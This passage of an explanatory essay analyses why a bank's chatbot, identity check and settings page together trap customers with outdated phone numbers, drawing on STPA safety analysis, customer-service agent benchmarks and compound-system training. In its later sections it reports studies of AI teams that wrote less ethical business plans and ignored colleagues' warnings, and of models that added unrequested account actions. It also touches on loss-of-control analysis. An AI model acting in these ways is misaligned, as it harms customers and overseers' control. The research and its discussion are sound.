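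Both the April version and the final law limit only how long the customer has to wait on the line. The employee can take the documents, end the call and spend a week checking them. The pension example is a strong argument against a deadline for solving the problem, so it applies more to Spain's limit of 15 working days.

Fixed waiting limits are also expensive when demand varies, because a company that wants to answer within five minutes on its busiest day must pay employees who have little to do on other days. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute requirement too rigid in March. The legislature then raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the option of an appointment, so an overwhelmed company can call customers back the next day. It also exempted failures that a company couldn't foresee or control.

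The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a prediction by InternetWorks, an association of internet companies, that the bill would push companies away from chatbots and toward help pages and forums. The final law weakens this argument because it requires large companies to offer a route to a person whether or not they have a chatbot. But the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to email or web contact forms, so a company could avoid it by steering customers toward those.

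The cost depends heavily on whether a law requires a human conversation for everyone who asks or only a way out for people who are stuck. If 1 in 20 of the bank's ten million customers asks for a human each month, and each conversation takes 8 minutes, the bank needs about 67,000 hours of staff time a month, or more than 400 full-time employees. Transferring locked-out customers after two failed passes took only about two employees, although they need more training and authority than the 400. The bank would also need similar transfers for its other loops. It can count failed passes only where its systems detect a failure, so customers whose problems the software doesn't detect still need a way to ask for a person.

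## How would a safety engineer examine the whole pipeline?

A safety engineer would start with the harm, a customer who can't reach their money, and work back to the rules that allow it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a widely used method for this. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, and that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

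### Accidents without a broken part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when the car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Every car parked on a moving ferry does this, so the devices disabled the rental cars. Although no device, car or ferry had malfunctioned, the ferries couldn't run again until enough tow trucks arrived.

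Another of their cases is closer to the locked account. An aircraft's thrust reversers slow it down after landing but are dangerous in flight, so software blocks them until sensors show that the wheels are spinning and bearing weight. When one plane landed on a very wet runway, its wheels skimmed over the water. The software kept the reversers off, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The pilots knew they had landed but couldn't provide the only evidence the software accepted, just as the customer can't provide the identity check with a code sent to a phone they no longer have.

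Engineers use older methods of hazard analysis to look for failures. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and trace it back through the failures that could have led to it. An FMEA of the bank's pipeline would list an assistant that goes offline, a text message that never arrives and a settings page that doesn't save changes. The customer with the old number stays locked out even if none of these failures happens. An analyst could add that the identity check sends customers to a page they can't use, but nothing in the method prompts this because the check isn't failing when it does so.

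Leveson and Thomas accept that studying parts separately works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and form no feedback loops, and if an analyst can examine their interactions two parts at a time. The weight of an aircraft meets these conditions. The locked-account loop fails at least the last one, because any two of its components work well together if a clerk replaces the third.

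Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organization, acts on something and receives feedback about it. The feedback shapes the controller's *process model*, which is its picture of the current situation. In the runway accident, the software's process model was wrong because it treated the plane as airborne. Engineers can use Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for ways control could fail like this.

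### The locked account in four steps

The engineer starts with the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. At the bank, these include a customer being unable to reach their money and a thief being able to take it. An engineer who left out theft would conclude that the bank should abolish the identity check.

The analysts then name the *hazards*, states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Here the hazard is an account that stays locked while its owner cannot reach an exit. This might do the owner no harm on a quiet weekend, but a lot on the day the rent is due. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that every locked-out owner must be able to reach an exit. Leveson and Thomas add a second form of constraint for when the first fails, which here means that the bank must detect when an owner is stuck and act.

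In the second step, the analysts diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The bank's managers, for example, might watch the containment rate and the money lost to fraud.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The teams' targets and budgets | Containment rate, fraud losses |
| Each team | The rules of its own component | Errors and response times of that component |
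| Assistant | Where the customer goes next | What the customer types in this conversation |
| Identity check | Whether the account unlocks | Whether the code is correct |
| Settings page | The phone number on file | Whether the customer is logged in |

The second constraint requires somebody to detect a stuck owner, but nothing in the right-hand column would reveal one. The assistant's feedback covers a single conversation, each team's covers a single component, and the managers' figures improve when a stuck customer gives up. Nobody receives a signal when a customer goes round the loop again. The three components' specifications don't mention such a signal, so a reviewer who checked each component against its specification would have no reason to notice that it was missing.

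In the third step, the engineer goes through the actions in the diagram and considers how each could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of *unsafe control action*. Two of the bank's actions illustrate them.

| Kind | Locking the account | Sending a customer to settings |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A thief goes on guessing passwords | A customer who can still log in gets no reminder to update an old number |
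| Given wrongly | The lock shuts out an owner who mistyped the password | An owner who can't log in goes to a page that requires a login |
| Wrong time or order | The lock comes after the thief has moved the money | The customer goes to settings before the account is unlocked, instead of after |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The lock stays on after the owner has tried everything the bank offers | Doesn't apply, because this action has no duration |

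Each entry has to give the circumstances that make the action unsafe. For example, sending a customer to settings helps only while the account is unlocked. The top right entry also suggests an easy way to make the loop rarer, which is to occasionally ask logged-in customers whether their number is still current.

In the last step, the engineer looks for the scenarios behind the unsafe actions. The identity check sends a locked-out owner to settings because its rule is based on the assumption that anyone who reaches settings can log in, and it gets no feedback from settings to contradict this. Leveson and Thomas describe a common version of this mistake, in which a controller assumes that its previous action worked because it gets no feedback to the contrary. The lock stays on because the assistant starts every conversation afresh and treats the tenth visit like the first.

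A diagram can also show where feedback reaches people who can't act on it, as Henry Dickson's complaints to a dozen Amazon representatives apparently did. The bank therefore needs two new lines in its diagram. A count of failed attempts should go to an employee who can settle the case, and a regular report of such cases should go to someone who can change the rules of all three components.

The bank could find this out without having thought of outdated phone numbers. A search of the workflow graph catches the loop only if somebody has split the steps by the fact that causes it, whereas a count of returning customers would catch loops with causes nobody has imagined. But STPA is a worst-case analysis that people do from a diagram, and it doesn't prove that a loop exists or estimate how many customers are stuck.

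### What the method has found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning: a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In all three, they found missing feedback between teams. For example, the people who build a model often use data that another group collected, and have no way to report problems to that group. The bank's three teams are in much the same position.

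The sepsis program also shows why auditing the model is not enough. Even if the audit finds the model's accuracy acceptable, a doctor could misread an alert and order the wrong test. The diagram also depends on the hospital's rules. An alert is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if they must follow it, the program controls them.

Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. It covers injury and other losses, such as loss of privacy or creativity. It also covers a kind of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do and its safeguards no longer fit. They didn't measure whether the three systems became safer.

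Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined an AI company that uses a model it doesn't fully trust for its own research. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for this situation. Using STPA, Mylius found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. These included technical causes, such as a command whose sender never gets confirmation that it worked, and organizational ones, such as security staff without the authority to stop a project that managers want finished. The comparison favors STPA because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

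*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) tries the method on a very simple system with an AI in it and finds it useful for identifying ways to lose control of the AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for companies that deploy advanced models. One is that the company must notice when a model has outgrown its safeguards, and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Like the bank's second constraint, this one requires somebody to detect that the first line of defense has failed.

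### Reliable parts and safe systems

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use Leveson's view to criticize AI safety research. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a program tells two groups apart. Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmarks, filters, red teaming (hiring people to attack a system) and alignment training mostly test or improve a model. Harm depends on how the model interacts with users, staff, managers and other software, so good results for the model are necessary but can't show that the system is safe.

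The identity check illustrates their point that reliability is not safety. Even if it could always tell whether a person has the registered phone, it would still keep out the customer whose registered number is out of date every time.

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters, and two apply directly to loops. One is about companies that push responsibility down to people who can't prevent the harm. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice gets the blame for missing its mistake, and a call-center agent who can only resend a link is in a similar position.

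The other lesson is that drawing a feedback line in a diagram doesn't stop people from responding to bad news by changing how they measure the problem. Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test on itself and found that rising interest rates would hurt it badly. The warning reached people with authority, who responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. A manager who learns that a thousand customers a month are stuck in a loop could similarly redefine "resolved" to include everyone who has stopped writing.

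*Unsafe at any AUC* uses selected disasters as its evidence, but many companies where staff are rushed and bad news is unwelcome have never had a disaster. The cases show how such habits can contribute to an accident, but not how much they raise the odds. Some cases also fit the thesis poorly, such as the badly formatted security software update that crashed computers around the world, because the update was a defective part.

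Kroll and colleagues also reject treating AI as a disaster in itself or planning for hypothetical future systems, especially when this distracts from current harm. Mylius used the same school of analysis to study a model that might work against its own developer. Analysts can't use STPA to settle that disagreement, because they choose the losses it starts from.

### Failures between agents

If the bank replaces its components with language-model agents, its analysts need some idea of what can go wrong between them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe six failure modes in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a government-supported report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization. They write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The table lists the six failure modes and adds examples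 from the bank.

| Failure mode | What happens | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error spreads to others | The assistant records the wrong reason for the lock, and the other agents act on it |
| Communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in loops | The note to the settings agent omits that the customer can't log in |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | All three agents misread the same unusual request |
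| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's mistakes | A reviewing agent approves a refusal because another agent already has |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent is wrong about what another knows or does | The identity agent assumes that the settings agent can change a number without a login |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own goal, and the overall result is worse | Every agent has a target for short conversations and hands difficult customers on |

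Only the entry on communication mentions loops, but at the bank any of the six could start one or keep it going.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually expose more people to possible harm. A company would begin with simulations, then move to limited use with real cases. Along the way, it would study records of how the agents behave, compare the results with a baseline such as the existing process, and have people try to break the system. Reid and colleagues want several kinds of evidence because nobody understands language models well enough to rely on one test.

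About 1 in 10,000 of the bank's customers gets locked out with an old number in a given month. A simulation of 1,000 randomly chosen customers would probably include none of them. A trial with 1 percent of the bank's ten million customers, or 100,000 people, would include about ten a month, but they would hardly change the average satisfaction score. The bank would notice them only if it followed individual cases to the end.

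The advice assumes that one organization controls all the agents, so it leaves out lockouts that involve several companies, like that of Mark, the father who lost his Google account. It also focuses on what passes between agents, but in the locked-account loop the customer carries the case from one component to the next. It covers how to identify and analyze failures, but leaves each organization to judge how serious they are and what to do about them.

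### Is it worth the work?

STPA takes time. A pipeline with 40 control actions requires 160 questions in the third step alone, and several scenarios can lead to each unsafe control action identified. Mylius listed 18 hazards, focused on one, and developed four unsafe control actions into full scenarios.

Mylius replies that a company can start with the worst losses and reuse much of the diagram later. In a trial at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Doing the analysis before launch would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Language models could also do some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) regards cost rather than value as the main obstacle to STPA, and points out that a tool of this kind is itself relevant to safety. It therefore applies STPA to the tool, including the model, the software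 that checks its answers and the engineer on call.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that several people with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for the last step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so reviewers can find gaps. Leveson and Thomas say their four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this holds only for the actions in the diagram. If the analysts forget that customers can also write to the bank by post, they won't discover the omission by checking for the four kinds.

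The findings depend heavily on where the analysts draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. This is practical, but analysts at each website that shut Mark out would then leave Google out of their diagram, because the website doesn't control it. They could still write down the assumption that customers keep their phone numbers and email addresses, and ask what happens when they don't. Kroll and colleagues, who favor Leveson's approach, warn that an analysis is valid only within its chosen framing, and that the more detailed it is, the more likely people are to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

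The hardest question is whether STPA prevents harm. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, it found every scenario the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some comparisons only STPA found the cause of a real accident the analysts didn't know about. Finding such a cause is better evidence than a longer list of scenarios, many of which may be trivial. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. Thomas also co-wrote the account of the Google trial, which estimated with hindsight what the analysis would have prevented. Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA for image generators and found STPA more structured and better at catching hazards that come from how a company organizes its work. They too looked at what analysts found and didn't test whether fewer people came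 to harm.

According to Kroll and colleagues, such evidence is scarce partly because an unsafe system can go a year without an accident. Aircraft crash so rarely that a better method might take decades to show its value. The problem is much less serious for loops, because about a thousand of the bank's customers get caught in this one each month. A bank with many help pipelines could choose half of them at random, analyze those, and make the recommended changes. It could then count how many cases in each half were still unresolved after a month, including those of customers who had given up.

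## Can alignment be judged for a pipeline rather than for each model?

The bank can judge its assistant by comparing its behavior with its instructions. The pipeline has no instructions, so somebody has to write down its purpose. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, explains that this has to happen before anyone looks at the results, because afterward people can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended, and "misaligned" then means little more than "it went badly".

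Großmann gives the example of an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers cause great harm decades later, anyone who judges alignment by outcomes would have to call that AI misaligned, even if its makers could not have foreseen the harm. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time.

### What the bank has to decide

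| Decision | A possible answer for the locked account |
|---|---|
| Whose intentions count | Owners want to get back in, owners and the bank want to keep thieves out, and the stranger with the old number wants no codes for someone else's account |
| Where the pipeline ends | It includes the assistant, the identity check, the settings page, the phone line and the branches, but not the phone company |
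| Which outcomes are exits | The account is unlocked, the bank refuses with reasons, or an employee who can change the number has the case |
| Who must be able to reach an exit | Owners with a current number, with an old number, with no phone, and with limited English |

The last two decisions depend on each other. A bank could give every group an exit by refusing everybody, so it also has to decide which exits are acceptable for whom. It should refuse a thief, but an owner who can prove their identity should get the account back.

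We can then call a pipeline aligned if it acts as the people concerned intend, judged by a standard the bank has set in advance. The standard requires that a stated share of each listed group reach an acceptable exit within a stated time, and that no component do anything forbidden. For example, the bank might require that 95 percent of owners in every group get back in within five working days, with no increase in theft.

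Basing the standard on what customers currently expect would be risky. Großmann points out that AI systems can change the preferences by which people later judge them. If customers get used to chatbots that don't help, they may tell a bank each year that its service is more acceptable, even though it still traps them in the same loop.

### Counting laps

As before, 50,000 of the bank's customers get locked out each month, and 1,000 of them (2 percent) have an old number. For simplicity, suppose the other 49,000 get back in on the first pass. Of the customers with an old number who begin a lap, 5 percent reach an employee who changes the number, 20 percent give up, and 75 percent go around again, so this is a loop with a rare exit.

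Let L be the average number of laps for a customer with an old number. Everyone makes one lap, and 75 percent then face the same prospects as at the start:

L = 1 + 0.75 × L, so L = 1 / 0.25 = 4

The same reasoning gives H, the share who eventually get help. Five percent get it on the first lap, and the 75 percent who go around again have the same chance as before:

H = 0.05 + 0.75 × H, so H = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

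So 200 of the 1,000 get help and 800 give up. The bank resolves 49,000 + 200 = 49,200 of 50,000 cases, or 98.4 percent. Only the 200 reach an employee, so the containment rate is 49,800 / 50,000, or 99.6 percent, with the 800 customers who gave up counted as successes.

The table compares the current pipeline with two changes the bank could make.

| Measure | Now | No employee can help | Every customer with an old number gets help on the first lap |
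|---|---|---|---|
| Components that follow their own rules | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Containment rate | 99.6% | 100% | 98% |
| Cases resolved, all customers | 98.4% | 98% | 100% |
| Cases resolved, old number | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Average laps, all customers | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Average laps, old number | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The containment rate moves in the wrong direction, rising when the bank removes the only way out and falling when the bank fixes the problem. The two averages over all customers move in the right direction, but only slightly. The trap is obvious only in the figures for customers with an old number, and the bank can calculate those figures only if it has thought of these customers as a group.

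The bank can count laps for each account without that insight. In this example, only customers with an old number begin a second lap. About 750 of them do, and about 316 begin a fifth. An employee who looked through those accounts would soon see what they have in common. The count misses the 200 customers who give up on the first lap, so the bank should also list accounts that are still locked a month later. In practice, both lists would include other people, such as customers who mistyped a code or no longer want the account.

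Even a good measure of the whole pipeline doesn't show what to change. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves that no single score is enough to diagnose a system that looks up documents in several stages before answering. An engineer needs at least as many independent measures as there are stages. The bank likewise needs records of each handoff, as well as the final result, to see where customers turn back.

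### Testing whole conversations

Customer-service benchmarks already score how a case ends rather than the individual steps. The best-known family, which includes τ²-Bench, began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records, and must follow a written policy. Afterward, a program compares the records with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

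τ-bench also introduced a measure of repeated success called pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate tries. If it solved a task in c out of n tries, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose k tries. For an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 tries, pass^4 is 15 / 70, or 21 percent. An older measure, pass@4, asks only for one success in four, and this agent would score 100 percent because it failed only twice. That is fine for a programmer who can keep the one version that works, but a bank has to succeed with every customer.

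Scores on the banking tasks have risen quickly. When Shi and colleagues introduced these tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5 percent on a single try. In a later update, they reported 37.4 percent for GPT-5.5, which solved 20.6 percent four times in a row. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Leading models routinely score above 80 percent on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks.

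If GPT-5.5 had the same chance of success on every task, it would succeed four times in a row only 2 percent of the time (0.374^4). The actual figure is ten times higher, so it must solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A customer with one of the hard problems would gain little by starting a new conversation.

However, a pipeline can have a high pass^k and still never help some users. If it always solves 98 of a test's 100 tasks and never solves the other two, it scores 98 percent for one try, four tries or a hundred. Adding tries lowers the score only when results vary between them, and the locked-account loop fails very consistently.

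The locked-account customer would also never appear in the banking test, because every task in it can be solved. Two reviewers checked each task and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. This makes sense for a test of agents, since an impossible task would lower every agent's score without measuring ability. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, lists leftover unsolvable tasks among the faults of the original. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* notes known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including policies that contradict each other.

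But a contradiction between policies is what traps the customer with the old number. To test a pipeline, the bank should keep such cases and decide how each should end, such as with a clear statement that the number can't be changed online and directions to a branch. *J-tau* also criticizes the family for its focus on English, which matters if customers with limited English are one of the groups on the bank's list.

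A test's success criterion can also hide a loop. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing would score 38 percent on the original airline tasks and 6 percent on the retail tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. Because refusing and not responding both leave the records unchanged, the test, like the containment rate, gave credit for customers who got no answer.

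Records can also look right when the agent has done something wrong. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on banking calls, points out that an agent could reveal private information without changing any record, so it also examines the conversation and the agent's actions. Asking the customer isn't a reliable check either. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed between 17.3 and 44.7 percent of calls, and the simulated callers often accepted wrong outcomes.

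*Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones in tests of this kind, so real customers may behave differently. For loops, the most important unknown is how soon people give up, which the bank can learn only from its own customers. In the lap calculation, raising the share who give up on each lap from 20 to 45 percent would cut the share who get help from 20 to 10 percent.

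### Training the parts together

If a pipeline can be scored as a whole, developers can train it as a whole. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, give an example of why this might help. They asked GPT-4 for three pictures of a cat getting angrier. GPT-4 wrote three captions, and the image generator DALL-E drew each one accurately. In one attempt, the captions described increasing anger but the pictures did not show a clear progression, even though neither model had done its own job badly.

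Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely. Wang and colleagues extended it to several models at once, using preferences about the final result. They also gave a formal definition of alignment for a whole system. For any request and any two possible results A and B, it requires

(how often people prefer A to B) / (how often they prefer B to A) = (probability of A / probability of B)^β

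If people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, the left side is 4. An aligned system then produces A four times as often as B when β = 1, and sixteen times as often when β = 0.5. The definition concerns only the final results, so it doesn't matter how the individual models behave.

They then trained a language model and an image generator to produce sequences of three images, such as scenes that gradually get brighter. An automatic scorer checked whether the images were in the right order.

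| Method | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| No joint training | 32% |
| Train only the image generator | 38% |
| Train only the language model | 65% |
| No joint training, but keep the best of four attempts | 67% |
| Train both together | 73% |

Most of the gain came from the language model, which writes the captions. Keeping the best of four attempts worked nearly as well as training both models, although it takes four times as much work per request.

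In a second experiment, one small language model drafted an answer and another improved it. A judge model compared the improved answers with the preferred answers in a data set. The pair won 12.8 percent of comparisons with instructions alone, 16.6 percent when each model was trained separately, and 19.8 percent when they were trained together. The test had only 193 questions, so the difference between separate and joint training is about six questions and could be due to chance.

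This method can't yet handle the locked-account loop. Wang and colleagues represent a system as a graph in which information never returns to an earlier point, and they leave feedback loops to future work. Their definition also compares finished results, and a customer who is still in the loop has no finished result to compare.

Other methods, which can change the connections between components, may be better suited to this. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods partly by how far they can change these connections. It covers methods that could in principle add the missing handoff to an employee, whereas training the assistant alone would only change what it writes before it sends the customer on.

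The training target matters more than the training method. If the bank trained its components together to maximize containment, they would learn to keep customers away from employees. If it trained them to maximize the overall resolution rate, fixing the loop would add at most 1.6 percentage points, and training might gain as much elsewhere with less effort. To make training prioritize the loop, the bank would have to score each group separately or give extra weight to the group with the worst results.

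### Can good parts make a bad whole?

Several studies from 2026 argue that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one copy of a Claude model with a team of copies on twelve tasks. In ten, the model or team acted as a consultancy and wrote a business plan. These ten tasks came from real cases in which US regulators had alleged illegal conduct, such as a lender raising its profits through discrimination. The other two tasks were to write software, one to recommend news articles and one to choose which patients to treat for sepsis.

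The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues measured ethics mainly by how well the plans followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. Human raters scored 74 of the plans, giving those by single agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and those by teams 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

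The records of the teams' work suggest two reasons. A manager agent split each task into pieces, and agents with a narrow piece, such as a cost estimate, rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Agents who did raise concerns by email got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which the same agents speak can greatly change the outcome. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that agents inclined to follow the majority can get stuck for a long time in a position that conflicts with their individual alignment.

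Großmann, who agrees with the general argument, admits that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. An agent that ignores a colleague's warning about illegal lending arguably was not. The studies do show that a model's good behavior alone doesn't guarantee good behavior in a team, and that is reason enough to test the team. The locked-account example makes the logical point more clearly because we can read all three rules and see that each is followed, but two of its components are fixed rules that can't be aligned in any demanding sense.

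One objection is that the loop could be a problem of product quality rather than alignment. A paper form that lacks a box for people without a phone is badly designed, but nobody would call it misaligned. Christiano's definition, which concerns what an AI is trying to do, supports this view, as does Großmann's warning about using "misaligned" for everything that goes wrong.

For a pipeline of fixed rules that nobody adjusts, the objection is right, and "alignment" adds nothing to "does what it is meant to do". The difference becomes important when the bank starts to optimize, because getting better at pursuing its target makes ordinary defects rarer but makes a wrong target more damaging. In the lap example, a bank that pursued containment perfectly would remove the last way out and leave another 200 customers a month locked out. Großmann cites experiments that found a similar pattern in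 training: optimizing an imperfect substitute for what people want first improves the results and then makes them worse.

So the bank can tell which kind of problem it has by looking at what it rewards. Its engineers have a reason to remove the loop as a defect if the bank rewards resolution in every group, but a reason to keep it if the bank rewards containment.

### Would an aligned model notice?

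Perhaps the assistant shouldn't be called aligned. A decent human employee who met the same customer for the tenth time would realize something was wrong and try to help. An assistant that doesn't may be following its rules without being aligned in Christiano's sense.

Some evidence suggests that better models do this. Shi and colleagues found that when customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents for the right way to escalate the case, while weaker models stuck to their original plan. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of the older Opus 4.1. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

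| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. On news recommendations, the newer model did better both alone and in a team, but the gap between its solo and team performance stayed the same. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the gap may now be smaller, but these results give no reason to assume it closes in every setting.

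Even if the assistant notices the loop, it may have neither the authority to help nor the evidence to tell an owner from a thief. It could still report the loop, but that helps only if someone at the bank reads such reports and can act on them. The agents who raised concerns in the consultancy made little difference because their colleagues left them out.

An assistant that takes more initiative has drawbacks too. Shi and colleagues describe models that did what the customer asked and then added something unrequested, such as a fraud dispute on top of a replacement card. Reporting the loop is safer because it doesn't change anyone's account.

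### Certificates and contracts

Großmann doubts that anyone can certify alignment for systems in open-ended use. One proof he cites shows that no finite number of observations can generally establish that a system behaves properly on an unlimited range of inputs. Other proofs show that checking a neural network for even simple properties can take impractically long. He acknowledges that these results concern the worst case and that narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions.

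A narrower claim is enough for the bank. Suppose it picks 300 customers with an old number at random, follows each case to the end, and finds that all of them reach an acceptable exit. If 1 percent or more of all such customers were getting stuck, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent get stuck.

That conclusion holds only for this group and for the pipeline as it was during the test. A new phone company, a revised policy or an updated model could change it the following week. Großmann therefore recommends continuous monitoring over one-time certification, and the lap count is an easy way to do that. He also warns that rare failures add up when many people use a system. The bank's 98.4 percent still leaves 800 people a month without access to their money.

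Another approach is to use contracts between components. If each component must either settle a case or pass it to a lower-numbered component, and the numbering ends at an exit, teams can check their parts separately. The consultancy results support this idea, since most of the constraints that disappeared had never been written into the smaller tasks. *Optimas* (2025) uses a similar idea in training. It gives each component its own score, designed so that raising it also improves the final result, and updates these scores as the system changes. Developers can then improve one component without running the whole system each time.

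But before anyone can write the contracts, the bank must decide what counts as an exit, for whom, and where the pipeline ends. It must also check that the numbered list ends with someone who can help every group. If the employees at the bottom can change a number only for customers with a passport, customers without one are still stuck, even though every handoff follows the contract. Once the bank has judged the whole pipeline, separate checks can keep it aligned with much less work than judging the whole again, but they can't replace that first judgment.

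### Who is responsible when no part is at fault?

Each of the bank's three teams can say that the other two are responsible. Similarly, each agent in the teams Shen and colleagues studied appeared to assume that ethics was another agent's job. Reviewers didn't solve this, because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. At the bank, adding a fourth team only to review the other three could even do harm if it made them less careful.

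No single part caused the loop, so it is more useful to ask who could have known about it and had the authority to change it. Großmann argues that the people who deploy AI agents, enable their actions or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable. At the bank, those people are the managers who connected the three components and set the containment target. They could put one person in charge of the whole pipeline, with the power to change any of the three rules, and judge that person by the resolution rate in each group.

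Under the negligence standard, this person wouldn't be to blame for a loop that nobody could have foreseen. But that excuse wouldn't last long, because about 750 customers begin a second lap in the first month, and even a bank that doesn't count laps could easily have found out about them.

The company that supplied the assistant's model is responsible for less. If the bank told the assistant that branches can change a phone number, and the assistant still sends customers to settings, the fault is in the model, and the bank can take that up with the supplier. If the bank never mentioned branches, the supplier has delivered a model that did what the bank asked.

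No one person could be in charge of all the companies that locked out Mark, the father who lost his Google account. Each website could at most assign an employee to help customers who have lost both their phone number and email address.
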